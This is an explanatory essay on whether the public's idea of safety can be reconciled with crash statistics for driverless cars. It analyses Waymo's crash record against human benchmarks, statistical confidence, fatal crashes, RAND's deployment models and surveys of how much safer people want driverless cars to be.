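# Can the public's idea of safety be reconciled with crash statistics for autonomous systems?

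## What people and crash statistics each mean by "safe"

An autonomous system does a job such as driving or flying without a person directing it from moment to moment. Engineers and regulators mostly judge its safety by counting the crashes, injuries or deaths it causes per mile or per flight. Most other people look at how it behaves, and when an accident reaches the news they ask whether a good human driver or pilot would have avoided it. The two judgements often agree, but when they don't, which one prevails can determine whether a government lets the system operate.

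The disagreement is easiest to see with driverless cars. The American company Waymo carries passengers in driverless cars that have a lower rate of injury crashes than human drivers in the same places. By that measure the cars are safer than people, but one of them hit a wooden utility pole that any attentive person would have driven around. It was pulling over at low speed in an alley in Phoenix, Arizona, on 21 May 2024. The car had no passengers and the crash hurt nobody. Waymo described the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator. The software could give a pole a low "damage score", and if the map also lacked a hard edge between the pole and the road, the car might not steer clear. Waymo changed the software and the map for all 672 cars concerned.

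### Safety as a rate

In crash statistics, "safe" means a low rate of harm per unit of exposure. An analyst chooses which events to count, which might be any contact at all, crashes with an injury, or deaths, and divides their number by the exposure. Exposure is the amount of activity during which those events could have happened, usually measured for cars in miles driven.

A hypothetical driverless fleet has 40 injury crashes in 50 million miles, or 0.8 per million miles. If human drivers on the same streets have 2 per million miles, they would have about 100 injury crashes over that distance, 60 more than the fleet. The human rate is called the human benchmark, and the result depends heavily on how the analyst chooses it. In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020), the safety engineers Philip Koopman and Michael Wagner warn against using a generic national death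 rate. They want the benchmark to come from conditions like those in which the driverless car operates. They also mention comparing the car only with unimpaired drivers, which is a harder test because it removes drunk drivers from the human average.

Rare harms are hard to measure with this method. Koopman and Wagner imagine a developer that has recorded 100 million miles of road data. A hazard that occurs once every 100 million miles on average has a more than one-in-three chance of being absent from the recording. If there are 50 such hazards, about 18 will be missing, and together those 18 will occur on the road roughly once every five or six million miles. The developer can believe the car is safe, based on all the available evidence, and be wrong. Careful analysts therefore give a rate with a confidence interval, which is the range of true rates compatible with the observed number of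 events at a stated level, such as 95%.

Engineers can also estimate harm without waiting for crashes. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes a method that multiplies three quantities for each traffic situation: how often the car meets the situation, how likely a crash is when it does, and how bad the crash would be. Adding up the products still gives a total of expected harm.

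### Two engineering definitions

Judging whether a crash rate is low enough requires a threshold. One option is positive risk balance, which requires that a system cause no more harm overall than the human drivers it replaces. The idea owes much to the German Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving's *Report* (2017). The commission's wording was slightly stricter, holding that a licence is unjustifiable unless the system promises "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". It added that technically unavoidable residual risks do not rule out a licence if the balance is fundamentally positive. A driverless car may therefore have kinds of crashes that human drivers never have, provided that its total harm meets the threshold.

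Automotive engineering standards define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, trace this definition through ISO 26262, the international standard on malfunctions in road vehicles. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and it is unreasonable when it is unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts". In practice, engineers list the hazards, reduce the risk of each until none is unreasonable, and call the vehicle safe. ISO 26262 does not explicitly require them to add up the risks from different hazards.

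A car can therefore be safe by one definition and unsafe by the other. A fleet can have low overall risk and still contain one hazard that nobody would tolerate, or have high overall risk even though every known hazard is tolerable. Koopman and Widen think that neither definition, as the industry usually applies it, is enough. United Nations and European Union approval rules bring the two closer by treating risk as unreasonable when its overall level is higher than with a "competently and carefully driven manual vehicle". British law has a similar standard.

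Both definitions allow for some harm, while dictionaries define safety almost absolutely. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) quotes the Cambridge Dictionary, where safety is a state in which you are "not in danger or at risk", and a law dictionary that has "out of harm's way". It contrasts these with engineering standards, which call a thing safe when the remaining risk is acceptable. *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for standards writers from the two main international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, says the public often misunderstands "safe" to mean protected from all hazards. It therefore prefers the term "protective helmet" to "safety helmet". Yet it defines tolerable risk as the level that is accepted "based on the current values of society", so on its account the public still determines how much risk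 is tolerable.

Nolte and colleagues found both the absolute meaning and the engineering one in the German regulation on permits for driverless cars. One paragraph requires the authorities to revoke a permit if they cannot rule out hazards to life and limb, which, read literally, would keep every driverless car off German roads. Another allows danger that does not significantly exceed the ordinary risk of local traffic.

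People don't always use "safe" in the absolute sense that dictionaries give it. They call flying safe though they know aircraft sometimes crash, and Nolte and colleagues themselves note that the public accepts risks when the benefit seems large enough. If absoluteness were the only difference between the public's notion of safety and the statistical one, a plain explanation of residual risk would probably do much to reconcile them. But people also consider things that a crash rate leaves out, and that difference is harder to resolve.

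### What the everyday notion looks at

When ordinary people judge whether a system is safe, they often consider how it behaves, what happens in individual events, who is harmed, and who vouches for the system.

A machine's conduct can count against it even when nobody has been hurt. In November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure near Burlingame, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026), and in San Francisco a driver filmed a Waymo car trying to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents had involved no collisions or injuries. By the end of the month it had recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according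 to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). These incidents very slightly improve Waymo's injury rate, because the miles driven inside the closure are counted but there are no injuries to add.

That is a good reason to look at conduct as well. A car that drives into closed lanes will eventually encounter someone working in one, and regulators should act before anyone is injured. Koopman and Wagner argue that when near misses are much more common than actual losses, finding and fixing their causes lets engineers gain confidence in a system faster than losses accumulate.

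The DMV is a regulator, so laypeople are not the only ones who use the everyday notion of safety. NHTSA reasons similarly when it looks for defects, and Koopman and Widen note that it has not historically weighed a vehicle's net balance of risk. Three weeks after the Phoenix crash, NHTSA wrote to Waymo (*Information Request ID PE24016-2*, 2024) about collisions with "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid", though it knew of no alleged injuries.

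That phrase is also an example of crash-by-crash judgement, which means judging a system by asking whether a good human driver would have avoided each accident. This method leaves out the crashes that a driverless fleet prevents, because nobody can point to them. In October 2025, a driverless car ran over KitKat, a well-loved cat in San Francisco. Elon Musk, whose company Tesla also develops self-driving cars, responded that "many pets will be saved by autonomy". He may well be right about the total, but the people who were upset were judging driverless cars by what happened to KitKat.

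Who gets hurt also matters, because a passenger has chosen to ride in the car and a pedestrian has not. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that human drivers in a city kill 80 vehicle occupants and 20 pedestrians a year, and that driverless cars would kill 40 occupants and 30 pedestrians. Total deaths would fall from 100 to 70, which satisfies positive risk balance, but pedestrian deaths would rise by half. This is a risk transfer, a change that lowers total harm but raises the risk to one group.

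The German commission wanted cars to pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users, and it ruled that the parties who create the risks of mobility must not sacrifice people who have no part in them. It would accept software that minimises the number of victims only if the software lowers the risk to every road user equally. It compared this to vaccination, where nobody knows beforehand who will suffer the rare side effect, so everyone has reason to want the programme. The pedestrians in the invented city object because they have no such reason, not because they misread the statistics.

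The public's idea of safety also depends on who vouches for the machine. Koopman and Wagner list several assurances about human drivers that have little to do with crash data: a minimum age, supervised instruction, a driving test with an examiner, and compulsory insurance. These all rest on long experience of how human judgement matures, and Koopman and Wagner see no way to get equivalent assurance for software from testing alone. Choosing another source of assurance is partly a legal matter. European countries require official approval before a car goes on sale, whereas American manufacturers certify their own cars. The German commission wanted public licensing and monitoring, with an independent body to review the guidance for programming the cars. Koopman and Wagner conclude that the most important factor in the end will be whether people trust driverless cars at least as much as human-driven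 ones. Crash statistics also depend on trust, because the company that runs a fleet normally reports its mileage and gives the first account of each crash.

### Three meanings of "reconciled"

Whether the two notions can be reconciled depends on what would count as success, and there are at least three possibilities.

The public might come to accept the statistics. On this view, the low crash rate correctly measures safety, and public opinion will come to match it as people gain experience. The German commission's precedent was the electronically controlled lift, which people feared at first but now ride without worrying. The commission also thought that scepticism about driverless cars was normal and that nobody should dismiss it as naive. Surveys and laboratory studies of how people weigh risks are the evidence most relevant to this possibility.

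The standard might instead adopt the public's criteria. Legislators would then require of the machine what people already require of a good driver, as Britain has begun to do. But it is hard to turn "a good driver" into something an engineer can test, and even a car that passes every test may have a poor record on the road. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, a 2026 methodology paper, argues that predetermined scenarios are insufficient and that evaluators also need an unbiased estimate of the overall crash rate.

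A system might instead have to pass both kinds of test, a low rate of harm and acceptable conduct. NHTSA came close to this in its letter to Waymo, where it asked for miles driven by month and area, and for a description of every incident and its causes. The German commission was also closer to this position than its reputation suggests, since positive risk balance was only one of its twenty rules. But if Waymo's cars do crash less often than people on freeways, California's ban sends some passengers back to human drivers, and a few of them will be hurt as a result. Anyone who favours requiring both tests has to justify those injuries.

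Most of the evidence comes from driverless cars, which have the largest public crash record of any autonomous system. Their operators have had to report collisions to NHTSA under a standing order since 2021. Mileage data comes from sources such as the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), whose figures cover cars with testing permits over twelve months. State databases of police-reported crashes provide the human data for comparison. Cars are also useful for studying the everyday idea of safety, because nearly everyone drives or walks near people who do, and so has a view of what a good driver would have done, while far fewer people have such a view about pilots.

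## Waymo's crash record compared with human drivers

In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, published *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the main comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers that Waymo did not write. The study, in which most of the work was deciding which crashes to count, found that the driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than people driving in the same areas.

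### Which crashes count

Dividing raw crash counts by mileage would make driverless cars look far worse than they are, because their total includes minor scrapes that are mostly missing from the human total. Until June 2025, NHTSA required companies that run driverless cars to report any physical contact, however slight. One filing concerns a car that scraped its underside while turning into a car park. Human drivers fail to report more than half of their crashes to the police, including about a third of those that injure someone.

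Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 records filed between July 2021 and December 2024. Removing duplicates, such as Cruise crashes reported by both Cruise and its parent company, General Motors, left 977 incidents. The researchers then dropped two with unusable descriptions and 239 that happened off public roads, happened while a person was driving, or were not really crashes (such as a parking barrier coming down on a car). That left 736 crashes from all companies.

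Three researchers read the descriptions of all 736 crashes and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. The answer was yes if an airbag had gone off, and probably no if someone complained of pain but then left the scene. Two of the three researchers had to agree, and they settled the remaining cases by discussion. They answered "yes" for 80 crashes and "maybe" for 79. To be cautious, they counted every "maybe" as a "yes", which brought the total to 159, or 22% of the crashes.

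Waymo's cars were in 89 of the 159 crashes, and in 64 of those the Waymo car had no human driver. The other companies' crashes, including 50 of Cruise's, were then excluded because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage.

### From 64 crashes to a confidence interval

Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a human driver in the study period, so its 64 crashes work out to 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had about 900,000 police-reported crashes in 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million. Both figures leave out freeways, which the driverless cars did not use at the time. At the human rate, Waymo's mileage would have produced about 203 crashes (4.06 × 50), so 64 is a 68% reduction.

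Some of that could be luck. The same fleet on the same streets in another four years might have had 55 crashes, or 75. Statisticians usually model counts of rare events with the Poisson distribution, in which the typical chance variation is about the square root of the count, or 8 for 64 crashes. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly twice that far in each direction, from 48 to 80, and an exact calculation gives 49 to 82. The human figure of 203 is far outside that range, so luck alone is not a credible explanation. The interval corresponds to about 60% to 75% fewer crashes.

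A confidence interval accounts only for chance, but the researchers may also have misclassified some crashes. The 736 crashes include 372 with a driverless Waymo, of which the researchers judged 308 too minor for people to report. To bring Waymo up to the human rate, 139 of those 308, or 45%, would have to be crashes that people do report. Across all companies, 16% of the crashes judged too minor had some police involvement. If the same share of Waymo's 308 were counted, Waymo would have about 113 crashes, still 44% below the human figure.

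The results vary by city. The table sets Waymo's crashes beside the number that local drivers would have had over the same distance.

| City | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Expected at the local human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 131 | 76% fewer |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 38 | 35% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 21 | 71% fewer |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 1.9 | 4% more |

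Two crashes are too few to show whether Waymo is safer than local drivers in Austin. The 95% interval runs from about a quarter of a crash to seven, so the fleet could be much safer or much more dangerous. The expected crashes in the table add up to 192, a little below 203, because San Francisco, where the human rate is lowest, has a larger share of Waymo's miles than of human miles. Using 192 instead of 203 changes the overall reduction only from 68% to 67%.

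Waymo's San Francisco result is the weakest of the larger samples, and the interval for its crash count (16 to 37) barely excludes the 38 expected at the human rate. That human benchmark may be too low, partly because it covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo drove mostly in the dense city itself. The federal estimate of human mileage in the area also rose by 29% between 2023 and 2024 while crashes fell slightly, which cut the human rate from 2.72 to 2.03 crashes per million miles. Teoh and colleagues suspect an error in the data or a change in how the state reports mileage.

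For crashes that injured someone, the reduction was larger, at 81%, with an interval of 68% to 89%. Waymo had 14 of these crashes, where human drivers would have had about 75. In seven other Waymo crashes, nobody recorded whether there were injuries. Even if all seven had injured someone, the total would be 21, less than a third of the human figure.

Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did. They were hit from behind 40% less often, though the confidence interval for that figure just includes no difference. If odd braking by driverless cars caused many such crashes, as people commonly suspect, Waymo's cars should be hit from behind more often than human drivers are. The study had too few crashes with cyclists (three) and pedestrians (one) to support any conclusion about either group.

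### Waymo's own figures and the choice of human benchmark

Waymo publishes its own comparison and updates it regularly. The version announced in September 2026 covers 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver through the end of June, more than five times the distance in the IIHS study. On its safety page, Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over that distance, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death. It reports 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, 86% fewer involving cyclists and 82% fewer involving motorcyclists. On those figures, the cars have not shifted risk from passengers to people outside the car.

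The 95% reduction is based on far fewer crashes than the 82% reduction. There were three crashes against about 58 expected for the 95% figure, and 183 against about 1,024 expected for the 82% figure. These expected counts are calculated from the published differences. Three crashes are enough to show that the reduction is large, but its exact size is uncertain, with an interval from about 85% to 99%.

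The human benchmark deserves as much scrutiny as Waymo's crash count. Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, about five times the 1.27 that Teoh and colleagues give for the same kind of event, though both sources call the area they cover San Francisco.

Part of the gap between the two benchmarks comes from Waymo's correction for unreported crashes. If 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police, the true number is about 1.47 times the reported one, and Waymo raises the human rate accordingly. This correction accounts for nearly all of the gap in Phoenix and Los Angeles. In San Francisco, the rest of the gap probably comes mainly from geography. IIHS averages over the whole urban area, whereas Waymo starts from the counties where it operates and gives most weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Scanlon, Kusano and three colleagues, all Waymo employees,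 report in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* that after the commercial launch in San Francisco, the human crash rate for Waymo's mix of streets was over 30% above the county's average.

Waymo's approach estimates how many crashes human drivers would have had on the same streets, which is the better comparison. It also takes more modelling, and each modelling choice could bias the result in Waymo's favour. The most debatable choice is the correction for unreported crashes, but the conclusion holds without it, as the overall reduction in injury crashes falls only from 82% to about 74%. Waymo's current rate in San Francisco, 0.67, is about half the human rate even if IIHS's figure of 1.27 is used, and it includes minor alleged injuries that the IIHS researchers would have left out.

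Absolute numbers are more sensitive to the correction. When Waymo announced the latest figures, it called them "unequivocal" and wrote that at least 841 people had avoided injuries. That number is the difference between 1,024 expected crashes and 183 actual ones, counting one injured person per crash. Without the correction, the difference is about 510.

Airbags are a useful check because they go off whether or not anyone is in the car or feels hurt. Waymo had 0.29 crashes per million miles that set off an airbag in any vehicle, 82% fewer than the 1.61 for human drivers. Waymo doesn't correct this human rate for unreported crashes, so if anything it is too low.

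Comparisons can also mislead if they count crashes for human drivers but vehicles for Waymo. A collision between two cars is one crash but involves two vehicles. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. The second figure is the right one to compare with a fleet's record, which counts each of the fleet's cars that crashes. Using the first would make Waymo look nearly twice as bad by comparison. Both IIHS and Waymo count vehicles or drivers.

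### Why deaths take so many more miles

None of this settles whether driverless cars kill fewer people. The US rate in 2024 was 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles driven, so a fleet could drive 50 million miles without a death and still be as deadly as the average driver, or deadlier.

A fleet has to drive at least 250 million miles without a death to show, at the 95% level, that its true death rate is no higher than 1.2 per 100 million miles. If the true rate is *r* deaths per mile and the fleet has driven *N* miles, the expected number of deaths is *rN*, and under the Poisson distribution the chance of seeing none is e^(−*rN*). A rate is too high to be credible at the 95% level if it makes that chance less than 5%. Setting e^(−*rN*) equal to 0.05 gives *rN* = 3.0, so the highest credible rate is about 3/*N*, which is 1.2 per 100 million when *N* is 250 million.

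Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, brought this argument into the debate about driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They used the 2013 death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles and calculated that the cars would need to drive 275 million miles. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. They concluded that developers could not prove safety by test driving before they put cars on sale. Waymo now has a much larger fleet in commercial service, and at its spring 2026 pace it would cover the distance in about sixteen months.

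Driving 275 million miles without a death would establish only that a fleet was probably no worse than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock calculated that if the fleet's true death rate were 20% below the human rate, it would need about 5 billion miles to have an even chance of demonstrating the difference, and 11 billion to have an 80% chance. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so an 80% chance of demonstrating a 20% lower injury rate would take 161 million miles. Waymo has therefore driven enough to show whether its injury rate is lower than that of human drivers, but not yet whether its death rate is.

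Billions of miles are needed only to show a small improvement. A fleet that was 80% safer would need far fewer, although RAND's formula is unreliable for an improvement that large. It gives about 180 million miles, which can't be right, because even a fleet with no deaths would need 275 million. The formula uses a bell-curve approximation that Kalra and Paddock themselves recommend only for more than 30 expected events. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), an engineering paper, criticizes RAND's model and similar ones by Mobileye and Volvo for this, and proposes a method for fleets with zero to ten fatal crashes.

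Exact Poisson limits avoid the problem. With one death on record, the 3.0 in the calculation becomes 4.7, and the required distance rises from 250 million to about 395 million miles. With two deaths, the distance is about 525 million miles.

### Fatal crashes involving Waymo cars

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash involving a driverless car in the federal reports through 2024. At least two fatal crashes since then have involved a driverless Waymo.

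The earlier crash was in San Francisco in January 2025. A speeding car ran into vehicles waiting at a junction, including an empty Waymo. Humanoid Liability, a website that follows such incidents, lists it as the first fatal crash involving a self-driving car with nobody inside.

The other was in Tempe, Arizona, at about 1:20 a.m. on 14 September 2025. Boing Boing (2025), citing local news, reported that an empty Waymo was turning right and yielding to a pedestrian when a motorcyclist hit it from behind. Less than a second later, another vehicle hit the motorcyclist and drove off. This sequence comes from a Waymo spokesperson. The federal filing, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2025), confirms the right turn, the motorcycle and the death, but Waymo wrote that too. Brad Templeton, a columnist who once advised Waymo, judged the car "apparently not at fault", according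 to Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault*.

Waymo reports three crashes with a serious injury or worse up to June 2026. That count includes any fatal crashes, so there can have been at most one fatal crash beyond these two. This limit is rough because the count covers only surface streets in Waymo's five largest areas and leaves out cases for which Waymo has not yet obtained a police report.

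Neither crash suggests that the car drove badly. Both still belong in the comparison, because the human benchmark also includes drivers who were hit while waiting at a junction, and removing blameless crashes from one side only would bias the result. Analysts could compare only the crashes that each driver caused, but they would then depend much more on the company's version of events. Reviews of individual crashes tend to favour Waymo. Teoh and colleagues thought the car was or might have been the main contributor in only 10 of its 64 crashes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed the filings on 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers.

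Waymo cars have been involved in two fatal crashes in 271 million miles. That count isn't directly comparable with the national figure of 1.2 per 100 million miles, which measures deaths rather than vehicles involved in fatal crashes. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times in 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 times per 100 million. At that rate, Waymo cars would have been involved in about six. If six is the true expected number, chance alone would produce two or fewer about 6% of the time, and three or fewer about 15% of the time.

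So the evidence points towards fewer deaths but is not yet strong enough to support that conclusion, and a single crash can change the result. Without a third case, Waymo would pass the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance at about 286 million miles, but with one it would need about 350 million. On 16 November 2026, a speeding car hit a Waymo stopped at a junction in Phoenix and pushed it into another Waymo. The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection* describes one person's injuries as life-threatening. Because analysts count vehicles, a death from that crash would add two to Waymo's total, even though both cars were stopped.

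Waymo says it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it does not report them separately. It points to the fall in serious injuries and to a simulation of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. In the simulation, Waymo's software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The injury data and the simulation are both good reasons to expect fewer deaths, but Waymo ran the simulation itself, and deaths may not fall by the same proportion as serious injuries.

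Citywide death tolls are fair evidence against the claim that Waymo has already made a city's streets safer, but they reveal little about how safely its cars drive. Streetsblog NYC (2026) objects that traffic deaths in San Francisco rose from 26 in 2023 to 27 in 2025, despite Waymo's claims to make cities safer. But human drivers covering all of Waymo's Bay Area mileage, 82 million miles over several years, would have been in about two fatal crashes, so even a perfect fleet could hardly have changed the city's annual total. The same article notes that pedestrian deaths in Phoenix rose by 36% between 2019 and 2023, but Waymo's driverless mileage there was then a tiny fraction of the roughly 25 billion miles that people drove each year.

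### Objections to the comparison

Waymo's cars are newer than the average car, and newer cars have better brakes and crash protection, so some of the difference might come from the vehicle rather than the software. The best evidence on this is a study by the insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, that compared insurance claims over 25 million driverless miles with claims against human drivers. Waymo reports 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers in general and 90% fewer than for drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021, so having a newer car helps but explains very little of the gap.

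The objection that Waymo drives on easier roads is harder to dismiss. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. Both comparisons exclude freeways from the human data, and Waymo's also adjusts for the busier districts where its cars work. Snow hardly affects the comparisons, since none of the cities gets much of it. But nearly a fifth of the human crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with speed limits above 45 miles an hour, and none of Waymo's did. The researchers could not correct for this because nobody has published human mileage by speed limit for these cities. They also did not correct for time of day, though this may work against Waymo, since 41% of its crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human ones. The safest reading is that the result holds for the kind of city driving Waymo has done so far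 and should not be extended to rural highways or snowy cities.

The human benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. They belong in it if a city wants to know what happens when Waymo's cars replace ordinary traffic. Judging whether the car drives as well as a sober, attentive person requires a different benchmark, which nobody can yet calculate properly because nobody knows how many miles people drive sober. Excluding impaired drivers can't overturn the result for crashes in general, because they would have to account for about two-thirds of all police-reported crashes to close the gap that IIHS found. Excluding them matters much more for deaths. Kalra and Paddock cite federal figures in which alcohol played a part in 41% of fatal crashes. Without those crashes, the expected number of fatal crashes would fall from six to between three and four, and Waymo's two would be unremarkable.

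Driverless cars also spend much of their time empty. Teoh and colleagues accept that this lowers the injury rate, but the effect is moderate. Of the 64 Waymo crashes, 31 involved a car without passengers. Among the 33 occupied cars, 15 were in crashes with a known or possible injury. If the same share of all 64 crashes had involved a known or possible injury, there would have been about 29 such crashes, still about two-thirds fewer than the roughly 85 expected at the human rate.

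The mileage comes from Waymo, and no federal rule requires companies to disclose it. An outsider can check the crash reports against police records and news coverage, but has much less to check the mileage against. Still, Waymo would have had to overstate its mileage threefold to hide a crash rate as high as that of human drivers, because 64 crashes would match the human rate only if the cars had driven about 16 million miles instead of 50 million. Because disclosure is voluntary, a company with a bad record also has little reason to publish. Cruise released no comparable figures, so this research can't show whether its cars were safer than people, and the evidence supports a claim only about Waymo. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), David Harkey, the president of IIHS, also limited his conclusion, calling the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited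 scale" and saying that the present system of data collection was not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

Zipper (2026) argued in January, in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, that the question was open for both deaths and injuries. He is still right about deaths, but his position on injuries became much harder to defend in July, when researchers outside Waymo used a different method and a less favourable benchmark and still found a large reduction in injuries.

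Another difficulty is that Waymo's record combines all the miles its driverless cars have ever covered, even though the company often changes its software, is introducing new vehicles and keeps entering new cities. The record therefore doesn't exactly describe the cars now on the road. An update can introduce a fault that earlier versions did not have. A fault may also not affect the injury rate, as when cars illegally passed stopped school buses, which led to a recall in December 2025. Waymo can reply that most of this driving is recent, since the cars drove more than four-fifths of the 271 million miles after the IIHS study period ended. The reduction has also been steady, as Waymo (2026) reported the same 82% for injury crashes in June, when its data ran to the end of March.

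How quickly crash statistics would reveal a less safe version of Waymo's software depends on how much it raised the crash rate. The fleet drove about 50 million miles between April and June 2026. At its usual rate, it would have about 34 injury crashes over that distance, with chance variation between roughly 23 and 47. Analysts would see a doubling of that rate within a quarter, but a 20% rise could easily go unnoticed for much longer. A version would need about fifteen months of driving at that pace without a single death before its own record could show that it was no deadlier than the average American driver.

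## Surveys of how safe people say a driverless car must be

Regulators have to decide whether to allow a driverless car on the road long before it has driven enough miles for anyone to know how often it kills people. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and her RAND colleague David Groves argued that regulators should not wait until the cars are nearly perfect. They compared allowing the cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. In the long run, waiting did not save more lives under any of the conditions they tried, and in some cases it led to more than half a million additional deaths over 30 years.

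The cars can save those lives only if people ride in them, and surveys suggest that most people would refuse a car that was only 10% safer.

### How RAND's model reaches its result

The model essentially multiplies the miles driven each year by the death rate per mile, separately for driverless and human-driven cars, and compares total deaths with those in a future without driverless cars. If total mileage stays the same, the share of deaths avoided is the driverless share of miles times the safety improvement. About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. Driverless cars that covered 1% of the miles and were 10% safer would have saved about 37 of them. If they had covered 80% of the miles and been 90% safer, they would have saved about 26,600. Nearly all of the benefit therefore comes decades after launch, when the cars are much safer and most people use them.

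RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 futures that Kalra and Groves examined. In one, cars that are 10% safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035 and account for 80% of American miles after 40 years. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators keep the cars off the market until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. People then adopt them faster, so they account for 80% of miles after 30 years instead of 40, but they save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

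Both futures assume that most people eventually switch. Kalra and Groves (2017) state in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* that the model does not predict how fast adoption or safety will grow, so the user supplies both rates. RAND also reasons that the cars improve faster when more of them are on the road, because their software learns from experience. If developers could improve the cars just as quickly with test fleets and simulation, regulators would have a shorter wait for a very safe car, and fewer people would die because of the wait.

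Kalra did not conclude that regulators should simply allow any car that beats the average. A backlash after one crash "could grind the industry to a halt", she warned, and might cause the greatest loss of life of all. She thought the right threshold probably lay somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. (RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse was president of Nuro, a robotics start-up, and said this had no influence on the work.)

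### Four to five times as safe

Liu, Yang and Xu (2018), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, surveyed 499 people in Tianjin, China. They randomly assigned each person to judge either human-driven or driverless traffic, and showed them a series of risks, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people. Respondents rated each risk on a four-step scale from "never accept" to "fully accept", rather than saying how much safer than a human a driverless car should be.

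For each group, the researchers fitted the share of people who accepted a risk against the logarithm of its frequency, which gave nearly a straight line. They could then use each line to find the frequency that a given share of people would accept. Half of the respondents accepted a yearly risk of death of 2.1 in a million from human-driven cars, but only 0.5 in a million from driverless ones, so driverless cars had to be about four times as safe for half to accept them.

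*Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers* (Liu, Wang and Vincent) repeated the survey with 549 South Koreans and compared their answers with those from Tianjin. The table gives the average ratio for acceptance rates between 30% and 80%.

| Kind of harm | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Injury | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Death | 5.5 | 4.7 |

The common summary that people want driverless cars to be four to five times as safe is based on answers about deaths. When asked about injuries, the Chinese respondents wanted the cars to be only 2.4 times as safe.

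The respondents also rejected the current risk of human driving. Half of the South Koreans would accept human driving only if the death rate were about an eighth of the country's actual rate, and half of the Chinese only if it were about a ninetieth of the rate estimated by the World Health Organization. Because people in both countries live with that traffic every day, the ratings may reflect what they hope for more than the most risk they will tolerate. The same caution applies to their answers about driverless cars.

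Goodall (2021), in *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles*, found another problem with the absolute figures, which is that the Tianjin questionnaire gave an American death rate only about a quarter of the true one. Half of the respondents accepted human driving at a rate 27% below the stated figure, or over 80% below the real one. The comparison between the two groups should be less affected, since both read the same statistics. Even so, the ratio depends on the wording. Based on the rates Goodall quotes, it was about seven at the 50% acceptance level when the questions gave deaths per distance driven.

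### Lower trust at the same stated safety

To find out why people are stricter with driverless cars, Liu, Wang and Vincent asked 292 Chinese students to imagine a taxi ride. Half read that the taxi had a human driver and half that it drove itself, but both taxis were exactly as safe as the human average. On ten-point scales, the students trusted the driverless taxi less (5.4 against 6.4), feared it more (6.3 against 4.0) and found the risk less acceptable (4.7 against 5.4).

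The researchers then estimated how much of the gap in acceptance was associated with differences in trust and fear. Lower trust accounted for about 0.5 points of the 0.7-point gap, while fear had no detectable effect. When they repeated the study with 273 South Korean students, trust accounted for a smaller part, about 0.2 of 0.6 points. But when they asked the Korean students whether they would ride, fear accounted for most of the 1.5-point gap in willingness, and lower trust for much of the rest.

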